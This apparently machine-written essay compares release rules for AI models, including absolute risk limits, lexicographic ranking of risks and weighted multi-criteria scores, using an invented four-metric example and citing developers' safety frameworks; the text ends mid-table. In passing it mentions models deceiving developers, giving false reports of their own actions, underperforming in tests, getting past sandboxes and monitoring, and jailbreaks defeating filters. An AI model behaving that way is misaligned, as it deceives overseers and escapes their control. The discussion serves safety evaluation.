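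The combined risk can be much higher than the limit on each individual risk. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance per year for each of four independent catastrophes. A model at all four limits has a 3.9% chance a year of causing at least one of them, and with ten such risks the chance would be 9.6%. Someone who considers 1% barely tolerable for one catastrophe may not accept 9.6% for all ten.

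Risks can also make each other worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, describes a model that is both skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods. If such a model could get past sandboxes and monitoring, OpenAI might lose its ability to track and control every other risk. A developer that sets its limits on hacking and autonomy independently could miss this danger.

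Judgements about different risks may depend on the same safeguard. If one filter keeps both biological and cyber risks below their limits, a single jailbreak could defeat both protections. Shared causes like this make it less likely that anything goes wrong than if the risks were independent, but more likely that several things go wrong together.

A developer can therefore reject a model on the overall judgement even if it meets every individual limit, but can't use that judgement to approve a model that breaches one. This prevents low risk in one area from offsetting a breach in another. However, the overall judgement requires developers to combine unlike harms, which separate limits had avoided, and the Code doesn't prescribe a method. A developer without a common unit could at least look for known interactions between risks and require more room below the limits when several risks are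 close to them.

### What developers' own frameworks limit

OpenAI's framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High on biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention.

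Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the 2025 version, it may deploy a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Critical models also need safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified them. The limit therefore applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, and OpenAI uses capability thresholds to determine when safeguards are needed.

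OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of danger, which puts the burden of proof where a non-inferiority test does. But it only partly halted training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level.

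The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it as models approached or reached its critical thresholds. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI mostly studies five other areas instead of setting limits on them: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. These areas can still affect a release. If a model is High in a tracked category and also tends to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would still hold. The deception and unauthorised actions that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra fit the area of undermining safeguards better than any tracked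 category, so a High or Critical threshold alone probably doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld that model.

To become a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria exclude most of the regressions that system cards report, such as those on harassment or emotional dependence. New laws have widened the list somewhat. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit rules in California and the EU. The framework adds risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

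Anthropic has moved further from absolute limits. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in positions where it could do great damage, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations come closest to absolute limits. At the lowest weapons threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams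 significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the remaining risk from each threat and overall, and explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. OpenAI's framework has no step for weighing a High model's benefits against its risks, although the word "sufficiently" leaves room for one.

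The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's framework. It sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and accelerating AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds" so that it can examine a model more closely before the model reaches a critical level.

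These frameworks do little about a regression that stays below a threshold. Anthropic comes closest by promising not to weaken its current protections against weapons misuse, which includes keeping its filters at least as robust as the original ones. This is in effect a non-regression gate with a fixed reference, but it covers only the safeguards, not the model's behaviour. In the invented example, any limit on the increases in false reports and self-harm violations would have to come from the developer's other rules.

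### When a competitor has already released the same risk

A limit is harder to defend if people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose a candidate model exceeds the limit for help with weapons, but a rival's equally capable model is available to everyone and easier to misuse. Attackers can use the rival's model, so holding the candidate back might prevent little harm while denying its benefits to everyone else.

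This is roughly why Anthropic changed its policy. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has a similar clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't increase.

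If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and proceeds partly because its own models add relatively little to it, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. If every competitor with a model that can automate AI research has strong safety measures, Anthropic also promises to match or exceed them, and to delay its own models until it can.

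The case for relaxing a limit is strongest when one model can fully substitute for another. For example, the EU Code's rules on protecting models from theft exempt any model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Many harms from one model add to the harms from others, even if the others are less safe. A teenager who becomes dependent on one chatbot is no better off because another company's chatbot is worse. If an agent deletes its user's files, a rival's agent working for somebody else wouldn't have done that damage. Even for weapons, a second model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to get past. If each model's safeguards failed against 10% of attackers, independently of the other's, 19% of attackers could get past at least one.

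Developers may also relax their limits in turn, each citing the other. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise would prevent this if applied strictly, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met and may know little about the rival's safeguards. Allowing a developer to relax a limit because a rival has done so also turns the absolute limit back into a comparison, with the least careful competitor as the baseline. That is even worse than relying on a bad incumbent, because the developer has no control over the competitor.

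A narrow version seems defensible. It would cover only harms where attackers can easily switch models, require evidence that the rival's model is as capable and as accessible, and lapse if the rival fixes or withdraws that model.

### Limits with more than two outcomes

A limit can allow for outcomes between acceptance and rejection. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a system that checks new versions of a multi-agent marketing assistant against thresholds for five metrics, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%. The developer promotes a version if it meets all five thresholds, rolls it back if any result falls below 70% of its threshold, and otherwise holds it for staff to examine.

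Over 38 test runs, the system flagged two versions for rollback, both because they cited too few sources for their claims. Without the citation metric, it would have promoted both. This supports setting a separate limit for each metric, since good results on the other four could have hidden the failure.

However, the 70% rule is poorly suited to safety. Seventy per cent of 95% is 66.5%, so the failure rate can rise from the permitted 5% to 33.5% before the system triggers a rollback. Some thresholds are also well below normal performance. The assistant normally completed 92% to 95% of its tasks, but the threshold was 80%, so its failure rate could more than double without triggering anything.

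In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose a system, tried out at a large bank, that sets two thresholds for each metric. A model that fails any *outer* threshold is rejected, and one that meets every *inner* threshold can go into wide use. The bank may use a model that falls in between with closer review or a narrower scope, provided it commits to a date for reaching the inner threshold.

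Suppose the existing limits in the invented example are the outer thresholds, and the inner ones are 1.5%, 3%, 1.2% and 0.6%. The candidate meets the inner thresholds for jailbreaks and prompt injections but falls in the conditional zone for false reports and self-harm. The incumbent does the reverse. The developer can release the candidate but has to add protections for the two behaviours that got worse.

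Ali and colleagues deliberately don't let a good result on one risk offset a bad result on another. They consider such offsetting suitable for ranking models, but not for deciding whether a bank can rely on one. They also expect that setting a limit on each risk would approve fewer models that the bank later has to withdraw than a weighted average would, but they haven't yet tested this.

Another option is to let only some metrics block a release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking AI tools that answer questions from a company's documents. Staff can set most metrics to block a release, send it for review or only record the result. But a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data or a detected prompt injection, always blocks a release, even if staff have set the metric to record only. Missing evidence never counts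 as a pass. A critical failure in even one test case blocks the whole version. This rule would be unworkable for a general chatbot tested on thousands of difficult conversations, but it may be reasonable for a small tool with a narrow task.

ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that Bernard Roy began developing in France in the 1960s, uses a more general form of veto. One option *outranks* another if enough of the weighted criteria favour it and it isn't worse on any single criterion by more than a set amount, called the *veto threshold*. The candidate is 0.6 points worse than the incumbent on false reports, so a veto threshold of 0.5 points would prevent it from outranking the incumbent, however much it improved on jailbreaks.

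This veto compares two options, so it works like a non-regression gate with a wide margin. ELECTRE TRI, which sorts options into classes, compares each option with a fixed profile, so it is closer to an absolute limit. Suppose the profile for an acceptable model includes 2% false reports, again with a veto at 0.5 points. A model at 2.3% could still be acceptable if it did well enough elsewhere, but a model at 2.6% could not. Ali and colleagues are stricter, since they require extra controls for any model in their conditional zone, however good its other results are.

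### Cliffs, drift and arbitrary numbers

A fixed limit of 2% allows the release of a model at 1.9% and blocks one at 2.1%, although users would hardly notice the difference. Any yes-or-no rule has this problem, including a weighted score with a pass mark. Intermediate zones make the consequences of a small difference less drastic.

Often the test can't distinguish the two models. With 1,000 prompts, a measured rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. In an extreme case from the bank's trial, one test measured how many required policy items a system caught. The inner threshold was "above 80%", and one model scored exactly 80%, which put it in the conditional zone. Ali and colleagues call the distinction meaningless without a margin of error and conclude that the bank should grade more items.

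A more serious problem is that a 2% limit gives a developer whose model scores 2.1% a strong reason to keep adjusting and retesting it until it passes, but little reason to improve it after that. A model with a true rate of 2.2% has about a 37% chance of scoring 2.0% or lower on a test with 1,000 prompts. If the developer tests five equally bad versions on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. Requiring the upper end of the margin of error to be below 2% cuts these chances to about 3% and 14%. This makes passing by luck much less likely, but it doesn't stop a developer from training the model to do well on the kind of prompt in the test.

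Limits also don't account for changes below them. The self-harm rate in the example could double from 0.5% to 1.0% without affecting the decision. A limit does prevent the drift that non-regression gates allow. The ten releases that raised self-harm violations to 2.5% under a gate could not have raised them above 1% under the limit. But a developer still has reason to prefer 0.5% to 1.0%, so it needs another rule for choosing among models that pass, or a gate alongside the limits.

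The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can say why the limit on a jailbreak rate should be 2% instead of 1% or 3%. A developer can try to derive the limit from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose people make 5,000 serious attempts a year to get help with weapons, and one success in 10,000 leads to an attack. A 2% jailbreak rate then means 100 successes and about a 1% chance of an attack each year. If the developer will accept only a 0.1% chance, the limit has to be 0.2%. But if one success in 1,000 leads to an attack, the limit has to be 0.02%. The most important input, the share of successes that lead to an attack, is a guess.

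Developers have found it difficult to set precise limits. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between its models and a dangerous capability level, but dropped the figure in 2024 because evaluation science couldn't support a precise one. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Vaguer wording avoids false precision but makes a limit easier to interpret loosely. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that OpenAI's sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

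Release rules without absolute limits also depend on numbers that are no easier to justify, such as the margins in a gate or the weights in a weighted score. A rough limit can be enough. If plausible limits range from 0.02% to 0.2%, a model with a 1% jailbreak rate exceeds all of them, and the developer can reject it without choosing an exact limit. The exact limit matters only for models whose rates fall inside that range, and there the developer can choose the lower end if the harm is catastrophic and irreversible. For self-harm or false reports, where failures are frequent enough to count and the developer can make corrections, it can start with a provisional limit and revise it as evidence from real use comes in.

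## Lexicographic priority: ranking the risks

A developer can't use absolute limits to choose between two models if both pass or both fail, but it can settle such cases by ranking the risks. Under *lexicographic priority*, it compares the models on the most important metric and moves to the next one only if they tie. Dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then, if that is the same, by the second.

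If *k* is the highest-ranked metric on which the two models differ, the candidate wins if

*C*ₖ < *I*ₖ.

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) gives an equivalent definition. Applied to failure rates, the candidate wins if the models' rates differ and, for every metric on which it is worse, it is better on a higher-ranked one.

In the invented example, the verdict depends entirely on which metric the developer puts first.

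| Metric ranked first | Incumbent | Candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related jailbreaks that succeed | 2.0% | 1.0% | Candidate |
| Prompt injections that succeed | 4.0% | 1.5% | Candidate |
| False reports by the model of its own actions | 1.0% | 1.6% | Incumbent |
| Self-harm policy violations | 0.5% | 0.8% | Incumbent |

The other three metrics have no influence. With weapons ranked first, the candidate would still win if it broke the self-harm policy in half of all conversations, or if its jailbreak rate were 1.99% instead of 1.0%.

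*Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (Fishburn, 1974) surveys work on such rules by economists and decision theorists. In the best-known example from political philosophy, *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) ranks a principle of equal liberty above the principle that governs economic and social inequalities, so a society may not trade away basic liberties for greater wealth. With this ranking, people don't have to balance the two principles, but Rawls concedes that the idea "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment". An AI developer who ranked risks this way would likewise have to decide only that weapons matter more than self-harm, not how much more.

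### The argument for putting catastrophes first

The usual reason for ranking AI risks is that some of them could kill enormous numbers of people. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic is worse than any number of everyday harms.
2. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, whereas developers can notice and correct everyday failures.
3. If avoiding a catastrophe takes priority over everyday harms, so does any reduction in the chance of one.
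4. A lower failure rate on the top-ranked test means a lower chance of catastrophe.

If all four are true, the developer should choose the model that does better on the top-ranked test, whatever the other results.

The premise about severity is most convincing when the lesser harm is trivial. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses the example of mild headaches. Many people think no number of them could outweigh an innocent person's life. But some of the everyday harms in a system card are more serious than headaches. A bad reply about self-harm can contribute to a death, and it is hard to see why an attack that kills 100 people should be worse than any number of suicides.

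Most catastrophes come in degrees, though human extinction may be different in kind from lesser disasters. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, imagines a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. If the government regards *x* intensive care patients as catastrophic, a large enough economic gain could justify risking *x* − 1 patients, but no gain could justify risking *x*. Stefánsson finds it implausible that a single patient could make such an extreme difference. An AI developer that defined a catastrophe as 1,000 deaths would have the same trouble explaining why 999 deaths are so different.

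Irreversibility justifies demanding stronger evidence about catastrophic risks before release. OpenAI could protect later users by withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but withdrawing a model wouldn't end a pandemic it had helped cause. Irreversibility doesn't justify giving catastrophic risks unlimited priority, partly because everyday harms can be irreversible too, as when a model's advice leads to someone's death.

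### Should a tiny chance of catastrophe outweigh everything else?

The premise about probability is the weakest of the four. Stefánsson gives the exact rule it leads to, which is to choose the option with the lower probability of catastrophe and compare other costs and benefits only if the probabilities are equal.

Suppose releasing a candidate would prevent 1,000 suicides a year but raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in a billion. The added risk is an expected 0.01 deaths a year, yet the rule would still block the release. If the attack could end humanity, counting future generations would make the expected loss far larger. But that argument relies on multiplying the size of the loss by its probability, so it doesn't need lexicographic priority.

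In 2008, critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified, but doubts that anyone could be absolutely certain the chance was zero. Under lexicographic priority, any chance above zero would have been enough to stop it. Almost every AI release probably changes the chance of a catastrophe slightly, so under this rule almost every release decision would depend on guesses about tiny changes in risk.

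Applying the priority only above a larger chance of catastrophe creates another problem. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three possible thresholds. If any chance above zero is enough, the priority becomes absurdly demanding. If certainty is required, the priority almost never applies. If the threshold is in between, two actions can each be permissible even though doing both is not. For example, if the threshold is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and two models each carry an independent 0.08% chance, the developer may release either one but not both, because releasing both creates a chance of about 0.16%.

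The developer could apply the 0.1% limit to all its models combined. Releasing the first would then leave only about 0.02% for the second. This removes the inconsistency, but the first model would use up most of the 0.1% even if the second would have done more good.

Some philosophers think lexicographic priority can survive these objections. Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that it can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and Smith builds on that work. Both would let people ignore sufficiently small risks. If driving to buy painkillers for a friend's headache has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, and the cut-off is one in 50 million, the driver may disregard the danger. This is a problem for AI developers because they can divide one risk into many. A one in a million chance of a biological attack is above that cut-off, but if a developer lists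 100 pathogens separately, the risk from each may fall below it. Smith prefers to define negligible risks by how abnormal the outcome would be, given the evidence, rather than by its probability. This may work for driving, where people know what normally happens, but it's less help with a new kind of AI agent.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Smith describes how this can work. One headache might have a badness of 1, two a total of 1.5, and three 1.75, with each new headache adding half as much as the last. The total never reaches 2, so if a death has a badness of 2, no number of headaches can outweigh it. But a 1% chance of death has an expected badness of only 0.02, so even one headache is worse. The method gives sensible answers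 about small risks but, as Smith objects, it values people's wellbeing unequally. The twentieth person's headache counts for about 1/500,000 as much as the first person's. Applied to self-harm, the method would make later victims count for almost nothing.

Rejecting lexicographic priority has uncomfortable consequences too. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that, on certain assumptions, anyone who accepts risks of small losses for chances of small improvements must also accept some risks of huge losses for such chances. People already accept such risks whenever they drive somewhere for a minor errand.

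### What the top-ranked test measures

The argument also holds only if the top-ranked test tracks the chance of catastrophe. The candidate in the example halves the rate of weapons-related jailbreaks. But if the new model knew more biology, and each successful jailbreak were therefore three times as useful to an attacker, the overall danger would rise by 50%.

More than one metric may bear on catastrophe. Weapons-related jailbreaks are an obvious choice to rank first, but false reports could be an early sign of a model that deceives its developers, and some people consider loss of control over such a model the greatest risk. The candidate model in the example does better on jailbreaks and worse on false reports, and a rule of "catastrophes first" doesn't settle which metric to rank higher. The developer could combine both into one estimate of catastrophic risk, but it would then have to weigh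 them against each other, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

A more modest defence is that ranking gives good results when the numbers are very uncertain. Stefánsson accepts that people who use the rule may sometimes do better in practice than people who try to calculate expected utilities from poor data. Rough numbers show when this might be true. Assume again 5,000 serious attempts a year to get help with weapons, and one attack for every 10,000 successes. The candidate's one-point improvement then prevents 50 successes a year, which lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.5 percentage points. If an attack would kill between 1,000 and a million people, this saves between 5 and 5,000 lives a year in expectation. Suppose also that there are a million conversations a year about self-harm, and that one policy violation in 1,000 contributes to a death. The candidate's 0.3-point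 regression would then contribute to three more deaths a year. The weapons improvement outweighs the self-harm regression throughout the range, so the developer can put weapons first without knowing how deadly an attack would be.

If the candidate had improved on weapons by only 0.01 points, the expected number of lives saved would be between 0.05 and 50, and the right decision would depend on where in that range the true number falls. A strict ranking ignores the size of the difference on the top metric, so it is a reasonable shortcut only when that difference is large.

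### Why ties almost never happen

Small differences are also the most likely to arise by chance. Suppose two models have the same true jailbreak rate on the weapons test, 1.0%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 prompts. They will have the same number of failures only about 9% of the time. The other 91% of the time, the developer will choose a model based on a chance difference in weapons results, without considering self-harm.

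More testing makes this problem worse. With 10,000 prompts per model, the two equally safe models would tie only about 3% of the time. A larger test detects real differences better, but it also gives equally safe models more ways to differ by chance. If the first metric is continuous, exact ties essentially never happen, so the metrics ranked below it have essentially no effect on the decision.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no single score can reproduce a strict ranking of two continuous metrics. If such a score existed, with higher meaning better, models with a jailbreak rate of exactly 1% would score differently depending on their self-harm rates, so their scores would span an interval. Models at 1.01% would need a separate interval entirely below the first, and every other possible jailbreak rate would need its own interval too. Each interval contains at least one fraction,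 and since the intervals don't overlap, each needs a different fraction. But there are more possible jailbreak rates than fractions, so no such score can exist.

The theorem doesn't apply to these test results because failures are counted in whole numbers. With 1,000 prompts on each test, the developer can reproduce the ranking exactly by multiplying the weapons failures by 1,001, adding the self-harm failures and choosing the model with the lowest total. With 10,000 prompts on each test, the multiplier has to be at least 10,001. The ranking therefore does have weights, and the weight on weapons rises about tenfold because the developer ran a longer test, which is not a sensible reason to change it.

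### How ignoring small differences can lead in a circle

The obvious fix is to treat small differences on the top metric as ties. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) discusses an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher score if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky calls this a *lexicographic semiorder* and notes that such a rule is especially appealing when the top metric is noisy.

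It can also produce a cycle. Here are three invented models, with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points on the first metric.

| Model | Failure rate, first metric | Failure rate, second metric |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Y | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Z | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Y ranks above X because it does better on the second metric and is only 0.4 points worse on the first, which is within the tolerance. Z ranks above Y for the same reason. But Z is 0.8 points worse than X on the first metric, which exceeds the tolerance, so X ranks above Z.

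A developer that starts with X will approve Y as a replacement, and then Z. Each decision follows the rule, yet the developer ends up with a model that the same rule ranks below X. If it then reconsidered X, it would switch back and could repeat the cycle. These are true failure rates, so better measurement wouldn't help. A non-regression gate that allows a margin at each release can also let a metric drift, but here the rule's decisions are inconsistent with each other.

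A release committee might not notice that its choices form a cycle. Tversky offered students bets ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. In a preliminary session, eight of 18 students had seemed likely to choose in cycles, and Tversky tested those eight over five weeks. As predicted, six of them tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring bets, but the better chance of winning when comparing the two extremes. When Tversky explained what consistent preferences would mean, the students were almost certain that theirs were consistent.

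In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalyse these data and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence that individuals choose in cycles. Whether or not people do, a developer that writes the tolerance into its release policy will get the cycle whenever it has three models like X, Y and Z.

### Priority until a model is safe enough

A better repair is to give the top metric priority only until a model reaches a stated level of safety. If *L* is the highest acceptable failure rate, the developer first compares how far each model exceeds it:

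shortfall = max(failure rate − *L*, 0).

The developer chooses the model with the smaller shortfall. If both models have reached the level, both shortfalls are zero, so the developer compares them on the next concern.

This rule can't produce a cycle, because a model's shortfall doesn't depend on which model it is compared with. If the level on the first metric is 1.5%, X and Y reach it and Z doesn't, so Y ranks first, X second and Z last. The developer would replace X with Y and then keep Y.

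Noise is also less of a problem when both models are well below the level. Two models with true jailbreak rates of 1.0% will both score 2% or lower on 1,000 prompts more than 99% of the time. With a level of 2%, the next metric would almost always decide between them, compared with about 9% of the time under a strict ranking. But if both models are close to the level, chance will still often decide between them.

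Rawls pointed out that in a ranking of principles, the later ones never come into play unless the earlier ones set definite requirements that people can fulfil. Equal liberty can come first because a society can achieve it. If the first principle required maximising total happiness, there would always be more to do, and the lower principles would never apply. Minimising weapons-related jailbreaks is similarly open-ended, but a developer might manage to keep them below 0.2%.

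In the invented example, suppose the developer puts weapons first and self-harm second, with a required level only for weapons.

| Required level for weapons | Result on weapons | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Both models reach it, so self-harm decides | Incumbent |
| 1.5% | Only the candidate reaches it | Candidate |
| 0.2% | Neither reaches it, but the candidate is closer | Candidate |

Any level below 2% favours the candidate. In the last case, both models would fail an absolute limit, but the priority rule still picks the one that does better on weapons. This is useful if the developer can't withdraw the incumbent straight away.

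### Lexical thresholds in philosophy

Philosophers have studied related thresholds, mostly for comparing populations. Adding up wellbeing seems to imply that, for any number of excellent lives, some number of mediocre lives would be better. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* defends a "lexical-threshold view" that still adds up wellbeing but avoids that conclusion. Roughly, it holds that no number of lives below a certain quality can outweigh enough lives above it.

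The main objection is that quality varies gradually. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* argues that if possible lives differ by small enough steps, lexical views imply that, for some good life, any number of lives like it is no worse than any number of lives only slightly less good. This is hard to believe when the two kinds of life are nearly identical.

Defenders can soften this break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value Superiority*, distinguish strong superiority, where *any* amount of one good is better than any amount of another, from weak superiority, where only *some* amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses one of their results to answer the objection. Even if each harm in a sequence can be outweighed by enough of the next, slightly milder one, it doesn't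 follow that enough of the mildest can outweigh the worst. For instance, enough attacks that each kill 999 people might outweigh one that kills 1,000, while no number of them outweighs a million attacks that each kill 1,000. There is still a break somewhere, but it is less drastic because it affects only large amounts.

Making the threshold vague doesn't help much. Stefánsson imagines a series of policies, each putting one more patient in intensive care and bringing a further economic gain. If one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, the government should accept every step. But the last policy is clearly catastrophic, so the government should also prefer the first policy to the last, and its preferences form a cycle, as the developer's did with X, Y and Z. If the rule instead forbids choosing when it is unclear which side of the threshold an outcome is on, the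 government may have no permissible option.

A developer can avoid much of this debate by treating its required level as a practical cut-off, chosen before it sees the results, for when to stop putting weapons risk ahead of everything else. It can do this without believing that a jailbreak rate of 0.201% is vastly worse than one of 0.199%, and a sharp cut-off is easier to apply consistently than a vague one. Rawls similarly argues that a lexical order can't be strictly correct in general but may be a useful approximation in some conditions.

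The approximation fails in two places. When jailbreaks are just above the level, a tiny reduction in them still outweighs any increase in self-harm. Below the level, changes in jailbreaks don't affect the decision, as under an absolute limit, so the developer should add a non-regression gate for a catastrophic risk.

The developer should also keep the ranking short. There is some reason to put weapons first, because an attack could do so much more damage than the other failures. There is no comparable reason to always rank self-harm violations above false reports, or the reverse. A false report about a deleted file is usually less serious than a dangerous reply to someone in crisis, but a large enough increase in false reports could do more harm than a slight rise in dangerous replies. Once the catastrophic risks are low enough, the developer still has to decide how much of one everyday harm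 to accept in return for less of another.

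## Weighted scores and multi-criteria decision analysis

A *weighted score* puts a number on how much one harm matters relative to another. The developer gives each metric a weight, multiplies the change in each failure rate by that weight and adds up the results:

change in score = Σ *w*ᵢ(*C*ᵢ − *I*ᵢ).

Lower failure rates are better, so a negative total favors the candidate. In the invented example, two sets of weights lead to opposite results.

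| Metric | Change (points) | Weight | Weighted change | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related jailbreaks that succeed | −1.0 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Prompt injections that succeed | −2.5 | 1 | −2.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| False reports by the model of its own actions | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 | 3 | +1.8 |
| Self-harm policy violations | +0.3 | 1 | +0.3 | 10 | +3.0 |
| Total | | | −2.6 | | +1.3 |

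A developer who uses equal weights is claiming that one more point of self-harm violations is exactly as bad as one more point of successful prompt injections, so equal weights are not neutral. With the second set of weights, the developer treats the self-harm point as ten times as bad and keeps the incumbent. Justifying the weights is harder than calculating the scores.

### How the analysis works

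Decision analysts have a standard method for this, called *multi-criteria decision analysis* (MCDA). For a release decision it has six steps:

1. List the options. There may be more than two, for example if the developer could also release the candidate with an extra filter.
2. Choose the criteria, which here are the four safety metrics.
3. Give each criterion a *value function*, which converts its results to a scale from 0 (the worst result in a stated range) to 100 (the best). If every point of improvement matters equally, the function is a straight line.
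4. Assign *swing weights*, which express how much it matters to move each criterion from the worst to the best end of its range.
5. Multiply each option's values by the weights and add them up.
6. Change the weights and the data to see whether the winner changes. This is *sensitivity analysis*.

*Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* reviews methods for judging medical treatments. On the second step, it advises analysts to choose the outcomes in advance and not to use mild side effects if they have data on serious ones. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it counted all harassment violations equally when it knew which were severe.

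The score in the fifth step is

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where *x*ᵢ is the option's result on criterion *i*, *v*ᵢ is the value function and the weights add up to 1.

Adding the terms like this requires the decision maker's preferences to meet a condition. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines two criteria as *preferentially independent* of the rest if the trade-offs between them don't depend on the levels of the others. If there are at least three criteria, and every group of them (including every pair) is preferentially independent of the rest, some additive score will rank the options as the decision maker would. The usual reference is Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2022) discusses whether the condition is enough. Dyer accepts that it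 is, with a caveat about analysts who draw up each value function separately.

The condition may fail for AI agents. Suppose a developer could reduce self-harm violations by one point, but successful prompt injections would rise by one point. The developer might accept this if the agent reports its actions honestly, because users can then notice many of the injections and undo the damage. If the agent often gives false reports, the same injections do more harm, and the developer might refuse. The acceptable trade-off between the two metrics then depends on a third, so no additive score can represent it. The developer could address this by combining two of the metrics into one, such as successful injections that the agent doesn't disclose. Keeney also gives a multiplicative formula for some kinds of interaction, but says the simpler formulas can be good approximations even when their assumptions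 don't hold exactly.

Keeney considered measuring preferences the weakest step in practice. One way to check the result is to compare the score with people's direct choices. In a study that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem built a formula for each of 20 US Air Force pilots to represent how safe the pilot thought it was to land in different conditions. They then gave each pilot 40 pairs of conditions and asked the pilot to choose one from each pair. The formulas predicted the choices satisfactorily. A developer could similarly show its release committee pairs of invented models and check whether the weighted score predicts the committee's choices.

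### Why a weight needs a range

People often set weights by asking how important each criterion is, but the answers are meaningless without a range of results for each one. Phillips and Zafiropoulos (2013), in *Supplement 2 to Wave 1 Case Study Report*, compare this to temperature, where going from 0 to 100 degrees is a smaller change in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. They instead ask how big the difference is between the worst and best results on a criterion, and how much that difference matters.

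In the example, a developer might choose these ranges. Each swing weight is the earlier weight per point (1, 1, 3 or 10) multiplied by the width of that metric's range.

| Metric | Range | Swing weight | Incumbent's value | Candidate's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related jailbreaks | 5% to 0% | 5 | 60 | 80 |
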